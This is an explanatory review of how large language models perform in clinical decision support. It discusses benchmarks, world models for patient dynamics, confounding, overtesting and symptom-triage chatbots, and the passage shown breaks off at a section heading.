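# Language models in clinical decision support: where they fall short and what other kinds of model are needed

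## What clinical decisions require and what language models are trained to do

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or a patient information or advice for a decision about one patient's care. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued new guidance on such software in January 2026. According to the passage of the guidance reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the term covers alerts and reminders, clinical guidelines, sets of standard orders for a condition, summaries of patient data, documentation templates, diagnostic support and reference information. Older systems mostly apply either fixed rules, such as warning a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact, or a statistical model built for one purpose, such as calculating a risk score.

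Clinicians now also use large language models (LLMs). Developers train an LLM to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions and often to reason at length. The resulting model can respond to almost any question a doctor types. LLMs do well on written medical cases, but many medical decisions depend on how one patient's body changes over hours or weeks and responds to treatment. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained on text can support these decisions.

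### What clinicians use language models for

Clinicians mostly use language models to find and condense information. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) polled 1,692 US physicians early that year. Of those who answered the question, 72% used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the 2024 share. Fewer used AI to summarise charts (28%) or help with diagnosis (17%). The survey covered all kinds of AI, so some of this use did not involve language models.

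Hospital usage logs show in more detail how people use language models. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a Brussels university hospital built into its patient record system. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it. Of these, 36.8% were for finding a specific piece of information, 26.5% for summarising, 20.7% for writing notes and 11.0% for clinical decision support. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks on Scout, a tool at Duke University's hospitals that searches one patient's record and cites the source of each claim. Of these tasks, 40.4% were summary and synthesis, 15.9% retrieval, 15.7% drafting, 14.7% evaluating or deriving something from the record, and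 10.9% extracting data into fields.

These shares partly reflect what the hospitals built. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, so its logs are unlikely to contain many treatment questions. Such questions are more common on OpenEvidence, a medical information platform that clinicians consult outside the record. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports on 270 million queries from 950,000 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026, of which 51.9% concerned clinical decisions. Diagnosis made up 13.9% of all queries and treatment 33.1%, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article on the same research. The article also notes that three of the researchers work for the company and that they did not measure the accuracy of the answers or the effect on patients. Some treatment queries may be simple lookups, such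 as the dose a guideline recommends in kidney failure, but much of what clinicians look up is meant to help them decide what to do next.

Errors can arise even in the short step from reading a record to making a decision. In April 2026, clinicians at Duke testing a discharge-summary task on Scout found that the model sometimes misread doses described in free text and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake, so Yeh and colleagues prohibited dose calculations, first in that task and later for all users. In Brussels, the assistant retrieved the right values for a bleeding-risk score but misinterpreted some of the score's components. A careful reader can catch errors like these by checking the record, but the record does not show what dose a patient will need tomorrow.

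### How a language model comes to give an answer

To train a language model, a developer first splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) over the whole text, where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. Training therefore favors learning any regularity that improves prediction, including facts about drugs and physiology.

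After this stage, a model can continue text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a second model to those preferences, and tune the LLM towards answers that the second model rates highly. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which uses the rewards that follow actions to learn a rule for choosing them. The reward here is a judgement of the answer itself and does not depend on what later happened to a patient.

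Reasoning and tool use are two further additions that matter in medicine. Developers use more reinforcement learning, often on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics and programming, to get models to write out long intermediate working before they answer. The field calls this reasoning, and users in Brussels could switch it off to get a faster reply. In tool use, the LLM writes a request in a fixed format, an ordinary program carries it out, and the result comes back as text. When a Brussels physician's question called for medical literature, the LLM wrote a search query, a search engine returned documents, a separate call to the LLM picked the best three, and the system added them to the LLM's input before it answered. An LLM agent works in repeated steps with tools, stored notes and feedback, and researchers have already built agents that dose insulin.

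A language model's weights normally stay fixed while clinicians use it, so everything specific to a patient has to reach it as text in its input or through a tool.

### Decisions about a changing patient

Clinicians have to judge a patient's present condition, how it is likely to develop, and how each available treatment would alter its course, write Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, and they usually see only part of what is going on. Two equations, in a standard form from control engineering, state the problem:

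*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *θ*) + *w*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *g*(*s*ₜ) + *v*ₜ

Here *s*ₜ is the patient state, the condition of the body at time *t*, and *a*ₜ is the treatment. The function *f* is the dynamics, the rules by which the state changes over time and in response to treatment. The parameters *θ* differ between people, and *w*ₜ covers unrecorded influences, such as a skipped meal. The clinician sees only *y*ₜ, a few measurements that depend on the state through *g* and include an error *v*ₜ.

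A hypothetical drug shows why *θ* matters. Each dose immediately raises the blood level by 20 mg/L. Two patients of the same age, weight and diagnosis receive a dose every 12 hours, but one clears half the drug in 6 hours and the other in 12. Just before the second dose, their levels are 5 and 10 mg/L. If dosing continues unchanged, the level just before each dose settles at about 6.7 mg/L in the patient who clears the drug faster and 20 mg/L in the other. This threefold difference is individual variation, and information about the average patient can't show which of the two a clinician is treating.

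A blood sample can help show whether a patient clears the drug quickly or slowly. The equation in the example is a mechanistic model, meaning that it describes known processes, and its unknown parameter is the drug's half-life. If half of all patients clear the drug quickly and half slowly, and the laboratory's error has a standard deviation of 2 mg/L, a reading of 9 mg/L before the second dose raises the probability that the patient clears it slowly from 50% to about 87%. Revising a population-based estimate as the individual's measurements arrive is called Bayesian updating. If a machine also adjusts the treatment automatically, using repeated measurements of its effect, this is called closed-loop control.

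Insulin dosing has this form, as do choosing fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis, setting a ventilator, and dosing any drug that people clear at very different rates. Other tasks don't, such as finding an allergy in a chart, summarising an admission, coding a visit for billing, looking up a guideline, or naming the disease in an already written-up case. In these tasks, the answer can be worked out from the available material, and answering changes nothing about the patient. Triage and bedside diagnosis fall in between, because the clinician mostly interprets what is already known but must also forecast whether someone can safely wait.

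US law makes a roughly similar distinction. The Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which functions qualify for the exclusion. Software that analyses medical images, or patterns and signals from a monitoring system, does not qualify. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) quotes the guidance as saying that vital signs taken at separate visits are generally not a pattern, whereas signal systems measure continuously or nearly so. The legal distinction matches dynamic decisions only loosely, since one blood sample a day can be enough to adjust a drug dose.

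### Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of a treatment

A model can forecast well and still be of little use for choosing a treatment. Fan and colleagues separate four abilities that people often confuse: forecasting a patient's condition, simulating how it would change under a stated treatment, comparing alternative treatments for the same patient, and planning a course of treatment with continual feedback. Comparing treatments involves a counterfactual, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment.

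The terms for these models are not settled. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a state will change. In the stronger sense, it predicts the next state from the present state and an imagined action. The computer scientist Yann LeCun used the term this way in a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Several groups have built medical world models of this kind. A digital twin is a computer model fitted to one patient and updated with that patient's data. It may use mechanistic equations, a learned model or both.

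The gap between forecast and effect comes mainly from confounding, a false or distorted treatment effect that arises when treated and untreated patients differed beforehand. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, half are severely ill, and doctors treat 80 of the 100 severe patients and 20 of the 100 mild ones.

| | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
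| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

Treatment lowers the death rate among both severe and mild patients. Yet 33% of treated patients die, compared with 18% of untreated patients, because most treated patients were very ill to begin with. A model given only whether a patient was treated will predict death rates of 33% and 18%. These predictions are correct as long as doctors keep treating the same kinds of patient, but using them to decide whom to treat could lead doctors to withhold a treatment that works.

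The remedy is to compare treated and untreated patients of the same severity, then weight each severity group by its share of all patients. If doctors treated everyone, the expected death rate would be ½ × 40% + ½ × 5% = 22.5%. If they treated no one, it would be ½ × 50% + ½ × 10% = 30%. So the treatment saves 7.5 lives per 100 patients, whereas the raw comparison showed 15 extra deaths. This calculation works only if somebody recorded severity and if the treated and untreated patients did not differ in some other way that affects survival. If doctors treated some patients because they looked grey but did not record it, more records of the same kind would only make the wrong answer more precise. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who receives treatment.

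The problem is harder when treatment decisions are repeated over time. Today's severity depends partly on yesterday's treatment and also influences today's treatment, so adjusting only at the start is not enough. The same difficulty affects off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients treated under one rule to estimate how a different rule would perform. Such an estimate can support a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, but the safety case also needs other evidence.

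### Three positions

LeCun, who received the Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known proponent of the view that training on text lacks something these tasks need. Brown University reports that in the lecture he called LLMs "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and complained that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their own actions. He also has a commercial interest in world models, since AMI Labs, which he founded with Alex LeBrun, has raised $1.03 billion to build them. HLTH's *AMI and Nabla Advance 'World Models' to Power Agentic Healthcare AI* (2026) reports that the clinical AI company Nabla will get them first.

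Williams, Kabir and Nakhooda (2026) argue in *The Inefficacy of Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models in Healthcare* that no learner trained on health records can converge on correct diagnoses, however much data it has. They name three sources of permanent error. The first is mistaken recording. If 80% of heart failure patients are short of breath, but cardiologists document it in 90% of their patients and hospital doctors in 60%, a learner that gets 40% of its data from cardiologists and 60% from hospital doctors will converge on 72%. The second is that patients with several diseases at once produce more combinations than any dataset covers, and the third is that the records leave out people who never sought care. They propose replacing LLMs with a structured reasoning system whose starting weights come from a panel of expert physicians.

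The recording and selection problems are real, but they support a weaker conclusion than Williams and colleagues draw. The argument applies to any model fitted to health records, including a model of patient dynamics, and LLMs also learn from textbooks and trial reports. The claim that 100 conditions yield more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe is wrong by some fifty orders of magnitude (2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰), and a model need not see every combination to handle a new one. Williams and colleagues also say that the total error is at least the sum of the sizes of the three errors. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so that sum is the maximum.

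A model trained on text can learn how the things described in the text behave. For example, a training text might list glucose readings, meals and insulin doses in order of time. The next token is often a glucose value, and the best possible prediction of it requires knowing how glucose responds to food and insulin, so the training objective rewards a model for representing those dynamics. Whether a given LLM does so depends on how many such sequences it was trained on, and hospitals keep most of theirs private. The model also learns what tends to follow a dose under doctors' existing habits, so what it learns about the dose's effect is confounded.

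Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*. They start from the premise that LLMs "are not inherently grounded in action-conditioned patient dynamics". They trained an LLM on the records of intensive care patients with sepsis and let it practise against a learned simulator of such patients. Afterwards, it was better at predicting which patients would die in hospital and which would need drugs to raise their blood pressure, even without the simulator. So neither the network's design nor the text format had prevented the model from improving. But the test covered only these two predictions, so it doesn't show how well the model had learned the effects of treatment.

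The opposing view is that larger language models with better tools will suffice. Its main backers, by LeCun's account, are an industry that has invested hundreds of billions on the expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence. The closest test in medicine is a contested study, reported by Spichak in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, in which the leading general models beat OpenEvidence on benchmarks. Spichak adds that independent evidence is lacking on whether either kind improves patients' outcomes. The study compared general and specialised products and did not address dynamic tasks. For those tasks, the better argument is that an LLM does not need the equations for drug clearance in its weights if it can write and run a program that solves them. It does still need to pick a suitable model, estimate the patient's parameters and detect output that makes no sense. Wu and colleagues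 gave three general LLMs access to their sepsis simulator without further training, and the results were mixed. OpenAI's o3 improved on four of six measures, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash got worse on five. Both models are old by now, but o3's gains hint that stronger reasoners make better use of such a tool.

Wu and colleagues argue that language models should be joined to models of dynamics. In their design, the LLM reads the patient's history and the guidelines and proposes several treatments, a simulator predicts the response to each, and the LLM then chooses one. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) pairs an LLM with a separate machine-learning model for appendicitis in children. These designs resemble tool use, since a simulator is also a tool. But the builders of a joined system choose the prediction model in advance and can test it by itself, whereas a general LLM with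 tools chooses the source of the forecast for each patient and may choose differently the next time. Joined systems are also limited by the simulator, which is only approximate. Wu and colleagues found that untrained LLMs would pick treatments that improved the simulated short-term signs but worsened the longer-term outcome.

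## Diagnosis and treatment choice from written records

Language models do best at clinical decisions based on a written case. Someone has already examined the patient, chosen the tests and written up the findings, so the model only has to name a disease or choose a treatment. Models still make mistakes, which may come from missing medical knowledge, the form of the input, unstable answers or poor reasoning about cause and effect. A better language model or a tidier record could remove some of these failures, but others may require a different kind of model.

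### Exams, published cases and emergency patients

According to the physician Peter Attia, leading models now score above 90% on medical board examinations, while medical students average 59.3%. An exam question supplies every fact about the patient that the candidate needs, so it mostly tests medical knowledge. Given these scores, a lack of medical knowledge probably explains few of the failures of current models.

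Open-ended cases are harder, and usually require a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the diseases that could explain the findings. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. It did slightly worse on cases published after its training data ended (73.5% against 79.8%), but the difference could easily be due to chance, so memorised answers probably don't explain the result. Medical Economics reports that a later OpenAI model, o3, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases.

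Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1-preview on five written cases about what to do next for a patient, and it scored a median of 89%, against 34% for physicians with their usual reference sources. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter by allenlimd, argues that this gap "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority over physicians". Graders awarded points against a rubric, and a model that writes at length has more chances to earn them than a doctor who answers briefly. But length can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 scored only 42% on the same cases.

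The most realistic part of the study used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The researchers took the text on file for each patient at three points: triage, the emergency physician's evaluation, and admission to a ward or intensive care. From the same text, OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians (senior doctors, here in internal medicine) each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The blinding worked well. When asked about the source of a list, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

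| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 led the better physician by nine patients out of 76 at triage and by two at admission. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two points. The two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time, so the scoring involved a good deal of judgement.

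Brodeur and colleagues warn that benchmarks, including several of their own, use cases that clinicians have curated and cleaned up, and so may overstate how well models do on messier data. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, extend this warning to the emergency comparison, which goes a little too far because the emergency text came straight from the hospital record. But clinicians had written that record, and it contained much of their thinking. An earlier version of the study, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, shows that the triage text included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, the second text included the emergency doctor's account of the medical decision making, and the third included the admitting team's assessment and plan. The two physicians read the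 same material, so the comparison was fair, but it measured how well a reader can improve on colleagues' work, which is a useful but narrower skill than working up a patient from the start.

The sample also left out everyone the hospital sent home. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objects to the phrase "emergency room decisions" in a press release, because the task was to offer a second opinion and involved no real-time decisions or management. Brodeur and colleagues similarly point out that emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. Still, o1 dates from December 2024, and its successors are unlikely to do worse at this task.

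### Deciding what to find out

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that had to gather the evidence itself. The test used the hospital records of 2,400 people with acute abdominal pain, all of whom had appendicitis, pancreatitis, or inflammation of the gallbladder or of pouches in the bowel wall. The model was first given only the patient's account of the illness. It then had to request a physical examination, particular blood tests or scans, and the test program returned the results from the record. Once it stopped requesting information, it gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

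Four hospital doctors were 16 to 25 percentage points more accurate than five language models on 80 patients, with all the information supplied. When three of the models had to request the information themselves, their accuracy fell by a further 11 to 13 points. One requested a physical examination in only 64% of cases, although every guideline calls for one. Another requested a pancreatic enzyme test for only 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis. The models often missed treatments that severe cases needed, and changing the order in which they received the information could change the diagnosis.

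Missing medical knowledge explains only part of this. When given blood results with their normal ranges, one model recognised only 26.5% of the low values as low, although this requires only comparing numbers. All five models came from the Llama 2 family because the database's terms of use forbade sending records to OpenAI or Google. As a measure of what LLMs can do, the study is now mainly of historical interest, but few later tests are as well designed.

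Newer models are much better at requesting tests. *MedAction* (2026) compares three models on 100 hard cases in which they had to order tests over several turns. OpenAI's o3-mini reached the right diagnosis in 62% of cases. The open model Qwen3.5-27B reached it in 46%, but a version of the same size trained for the task reached it in 70%, with test costs per case about 13% lower than o3-mini's. Much of the weakness was therefore in a skill that models can learn through further training. Sivanathan and colleagues describe another recent system, an agent connected to the patient record. Its developers reported that it outperformed physicians on a subset of more than 500 emergency cases. The patient histories came from discharge summaries that clinicians had already written, and the developers excluded patients with incomplete documentation.

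These studies did not directly repeat the abdominal pain study, and a model that is better at requesting tests may still be swayed by the sequence in which it receives information. Working from a patient's own account is harder still, because the missing fact may not be in any record.

### Keeping several diagnoses open

A model that leaves out a possible disease at the start may never order the test that would reveal it. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case moves from the differential (the list of possible diagnoses) through testing to the final diagnosis and management, with new information along the way. All the models were good at the final diagnosis, but on the differential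 they often failed more than 80% of the time.

Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle on one answer too early, where clinicians would keep several possibilities in mind. The problem may be milder than that, because the models probably got most of each list of diagnoses right but seldom all of it. An answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question has eight candidate diagnoses and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will fail about 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). On the study's separate accuracy measure, which appears to give partial credit, the models scored only 8 points lower on questions about differential diagnosis than on questions about tests, and 21 points lower than on final diagnosis.

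The study's overall score also makes the differences between models look larger. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy on five types of question as the corners of a pentagon, then divide its area by that of a perfect pentagon. For accuracies *r*₁ to *r*₅, this works out as

(*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + *r*₃*r*₄ + *r*₄*r*₅ + *r*₅*r*₁) / 5.

A model with the same accuracy *r* on every type therefore scores *r*². Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, so the models would score 0.66 to 0.81 even if none did worse on some types than on others. The reported scores, 0.64 to 0.78, are only slightly lower.

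Even so, the weakness at differentials seems real. The study's corresponding author told Medical Economics that when his team put the same questions to an earlier model in February 2023, the differential was also by far the worst part. Models have improved overall since then without closing this gap. On the emergency-style teaching cases in the Boston study, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the physicians. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the weakness, because the same models usually name the disease once they have the test results. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the 21-model study, points out that the models received those results even when they had failed at the differential. With a real patient, the results available depend on which tests someone thought to order.

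It is harder to say how today's best models would do, because the researchers tested the newest ones without their full capabilities, leaving reasoning switched off wherever a setting allowed it. Models built for reasoning averaged 0.76 on the pentagon score, and the others averaged 0.67.

### Original reports and prepared summaries

In severe aortic stenosis, the valve through which blood leaves the heart has narrowed dangerously. Doctors can replace it by open surgery or through a catheter, depending on the patient's age, surgical risk, other diseases and anatomy. Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to choose a treatment for each of 80 patients at a Berlin heart centre, where a team of specialists had already made the choice. The models read either the original discharge letters and scan reports or a short summary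 that physicians had prepared, and the researchers tested each version with and without an extract from the treatment guidelines.

They measured agreement with the team by Cohen's κ, defined as (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching decisions and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The correction for chance matters because 56 of the 80 patients had the catheter procedure, so a model that always chose it would match the team 70% of the time but get a κ of zero. The models' κ ranged from −0.47 to 0.22 with the original reports and from −0.02 to 0.63 with summaries and guidelines together.

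Most of this failure seems to come from the form of the input. PaLM 2, one of Google's older models, had the guidelines in its prompt when it recommended the catheter procedure for a 56-year-old man whose only other illness was high blood pressure. It justified this by citing severe frailty and previous heart surgery, both of which it had invented. It applied the rule for high-risk patients correctly, but to false information about the patient. The summaries helped because physicians had already done part of the work by filling in a template with the facts that the heart team considers relevant to the decision.

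The newest models in the study were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so its results may not apply to current ones. Hospitals now run newer models over whole patient records, but the misread doses at Duke suggest that the problem has not completely gone away.

LLMs can also accept a false entry in the record and reason from it. Sivanathan and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers planted a made-up laboratory value, physical sign or disease in the prompt. LLMs accepted the false detail and reasoned from it in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the safeguards. Hospital staff often copy old notes into new ones, so one wrong diagnosis can appear many times in a real chart and look well established.

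### Answers that change

Landon, Savage and colleagues wrote four short scenarios about hospital patients whose best management is debatable, and gave each scenario to six models five times. They describe the results, published in October 2025, in a post for Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The models gave conflicting answers, as six doctors probably would, and the same model often gave contradictory answers to an identical prompt. OpenEvidence, the only specialised medical product tested, was the most consistent.

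Some of this variation arises because a program normally draws each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. If a model gives one treatment a 60% probability and another 40%, five runs will all give the same answer only about 9% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). A single run can produce a confident paragraph that doesn't show the 40% probability of the other treatment. A change of answer may therefore mean only that the decision is close, and the spread over several runs gives a clinician a rough idea of how close. Penn LDI recommends asking again or trying a second model.

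Developers can get the same answer from a model each time by always selecting the most probable token. When Roeschl and colleagues did this for the heart valve patients, the larger models gave the same recommendation in all ten runs. These models included PaLM 2, whose recommendations were consistent but still wrong.

Answers that change when the same facts are reordered, as with the abdominal pain patients, are a worse problem, because the order of the notes gives no information about the disease. Models will keep giving mixed answers on close decisions however good they become, and Swan (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* that recent models still have difficulty where medical experts disagree.

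### Questions about cause and effect

Choosing a treatment requires predicting its effects. In *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios*, Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues (2025) tested the causal reasoning of o1 and a small open model, Llama 3.2, with 99 questions about eight common blood tests. A third of the questions concerned association, such as whether older women who smoke tend to have higher HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over recent months. Another third concerned intervention, such as how a 61-year-old woman's HbA1c of 8.2 would change in seven months if she stopped smoking. The rest were counterfactual, such as whether her HbA1c would still be 8.2 if she had never smoked.

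Four medically trained raters judged 66 answers of each type, and a majority of raters accepted 45 on association, 60 on intervention and 54 on counterfactuals. By this count the models did worst on association, which needs no causal reasoning, although Bhasuran and colleagues call counterfactuals the models' weakest area. The finer statistics deserve little weight, because o1's specificity is 0.93 in the abstract but 0.70 in the results table.

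Both models can evidently predict which way common causes move common blood test results. But most of the questions require only a direction, which a textbook can supply. In the smoking example, o1 answered that HbA1c would fall, adding that individual responses vary. Many people gain weight after they stop smoking, which can raise HbA1c, and nothing in the question shows which effect would be larger in this woman. Nobody can observe her life as a non-smoker either, so the raters could judge only whether an answer sounded plausible. A model could therefore score well without any estimate of *θ*, the parameters that distinguish one patient from another.

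A language model that applies general rules can miss details that matter for a particular patient, as a study of liver cancer shows. According to ecancer's *LLM treatment advice agrees with physician recommendations in early stage HCC*, LLMs gave more weight to the size and number of tumours, whereas physicians put liver function first. Patients whose treatment matched the LLM's advice lived longer than other patients when the disease was early, but died sooner when it was advanced.

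The survival pattern in advanced disease could be due to confounding rather than harmful advice from the models. Guidelines recommend drugs that act on the whole body at that stage, but The ASCO Post reports that physicians instead treated the tumour directly when a patient's liver still worked well. The patients whose treatment differed from the guidelines therefore had healthier livers, and they would probably have lived longer under either treatment. The survival figures can't show which advice was better, but they do suggest that the physicians were responding to the state of the patient's liver and that the models gave it less weight.

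### Too many tests

Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues asked 24 AI systems to write care plans for 200 real outpatient and emergency visits, then priced the tests and referrals at 2026 Medicare rates. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that plans from the 20 general-purpose models cost an average of $314 per visit, 3.2 times the physicians' $97. Tests accounted for $105 of the $217 difference. Averages for individual models ranged from $209 to $599. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) reports that recommendations from the systems built for medicine were no more restrained than those from general chatbots.

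Most of the extra testing came at the 66.5% of visits where the physician had ordered no tests. Depending on the model, the AI plans added tests at 45% to 79% of those visits, often a standard set of blood tests. The plans commonly included a comprehensive metabolic panel, which contains 14 measurements. Laboratories usually set each normal range to cover 95% of healthy people. If the results were independent, 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%, of healthy people would have at least one abnormal value, and some of them would have further tests as a result.

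The models' excess testing seems more likely to come from how developers train them than from a lack of knowledge. Swan reports that chatbots can identify unnecessary tests when researchers ask them to. Telling the models to watch costs also made their plans cheaper, though still more expensive than the physicians'. In training, people who compare two answers may well prefer the more thorough one, and an extra test has no downside for the model. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes an evaluation on whole simulated cases, in which the model had to act as well as diagnose. There too, the model tended to order more tests than an experienced physician, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Manage an Entire Medical Decision Process*.

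LLM systems can save money when designed to do so. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that on 56 complex cases, a Microsoft diagnostic tool with a limited test budget found the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did and spent $2,396 per case, compared with the physicians' $2,963. The comparison overstates the tool's advantage because the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The cases also differed from ordinary visits, at most of which the physicians ordered no tests. Each of the 56 patients had a disease that was hard to find, so choosing the right test saved money.

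Not all the extra spending in the 200-visit study was waste. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included something the physician had left out. The $97 may also be too low, if some physicians ordered tests they did not write down. The models worked only from the notes, whereas the physicians had seen the patients. A physician who ordered nothing may have noticed that the patient looked well or remembered a normal result from the month before.

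## Triage of people who describe their own symptoms

Triage is the decision about how urgently someone needs care and where they should get it. When people describe their own symptoms to a chatbot, nobody has examined them or picked out the relevant facts, and the most important detail may never come up. After each message, the chatbot has to choose between asking another question, sending the person to an emergency department, and recommending something less urgent.

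### When to ask and when to escalate

Missing an emergency usually does far more harm than raising a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has an emergency, *M* the harm from missing one, and *F* the cost of a false alarm, such as a wasted trip to hospital and an unnecessary scan. Keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of *pM*, and sending them to hospital has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Hospital is the better choice when

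*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing an emergency is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for sending a patient to hospital is a 1/201 chance of an emergency, or about 0.5%. A patient may therefore need to go to hospital even when an emergency is very unlikely.

A sudden headache can be a sign of subarachnoid haemorrhage, or bleeding around the brain. The pain often peaks within seconds. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of every 10,000 people who report a new headache have this bleeding. The probability is 0.2%, below the 0.5% threshold, so the rule would keep them all at home. Suppose the chatbot first asks whether the pain peaked within seconds. Of the 20 people with bleeding, 18 say yes, but so do 499 of the other 9,980. For these 517 people the probability rises to 3.5%, seven times the threshold, so all of them should go to hospital, although more than 96% don't have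 the bleeding. For those who say no, the probability falls to 0.02%.

If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed case as 200, keeping all 10,000 people at home causes 4,000 units of harm and sending them all to hospital causes 9,980. Asking the question and then applying the rule causes 899 units, from 499 false alarms and two missed cases. A chatbot that weighs the harms correctly but never asks the question would do more than four times as much harm as one that asks.

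Real histories are harder because one answer is seldom decisive. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a proof that when no single answer is decisive, a system that always asks the most informative next question can do badly. It may need to plan several questions ahead.

### Chatbots in the hands of the public

In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public read common medical scenarios and decided whether and where to seek care. Some used a language model, and the rest, the control group, used any other source they liked. Sivanathan and colleagues report that the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers gave them the case directly. People using the same models identified it in less than 34.5% and did no better than the control group.

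Both the people and the models contributed to this drop. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes users who left out information or misread the answer, and models that focused on a single term or responded inconsistently to similar symptoms. Sivanathan and colleagues conclude that the model had enough knowledge to ask but "did not have the objective to ask". That can explain only part of the result, because the models often named the right condition during the conversation, but it was missing from the final decision.

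The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in 2024, and its participants described a scenario rather than their own illness. *SymptomAI* (2026), a newer and much larger study, gives a better picture of what chatbots can do. It randomly assigned 13,917 people using the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a symptom chatbot. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the versions that interviewed users systematically before giving a diagnosis did better than the one that let the user lead, and their lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than those of clinicians who worked from the same conversations.

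The clinicians could not ask questions of their own, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot interviews better than a doctor. But the interviewing versions had instructions to ask follow-up questions, which suggests that developers can fix some of the weakness without retraining the model. The wording matters, since in an earlier experiment telling a model to gather more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. *SymptomAI* dealt with everyday complaints, so it provides little evidence of how often a chatbot would miss an emergency.

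### How often ChatGPT Health misses an emergency

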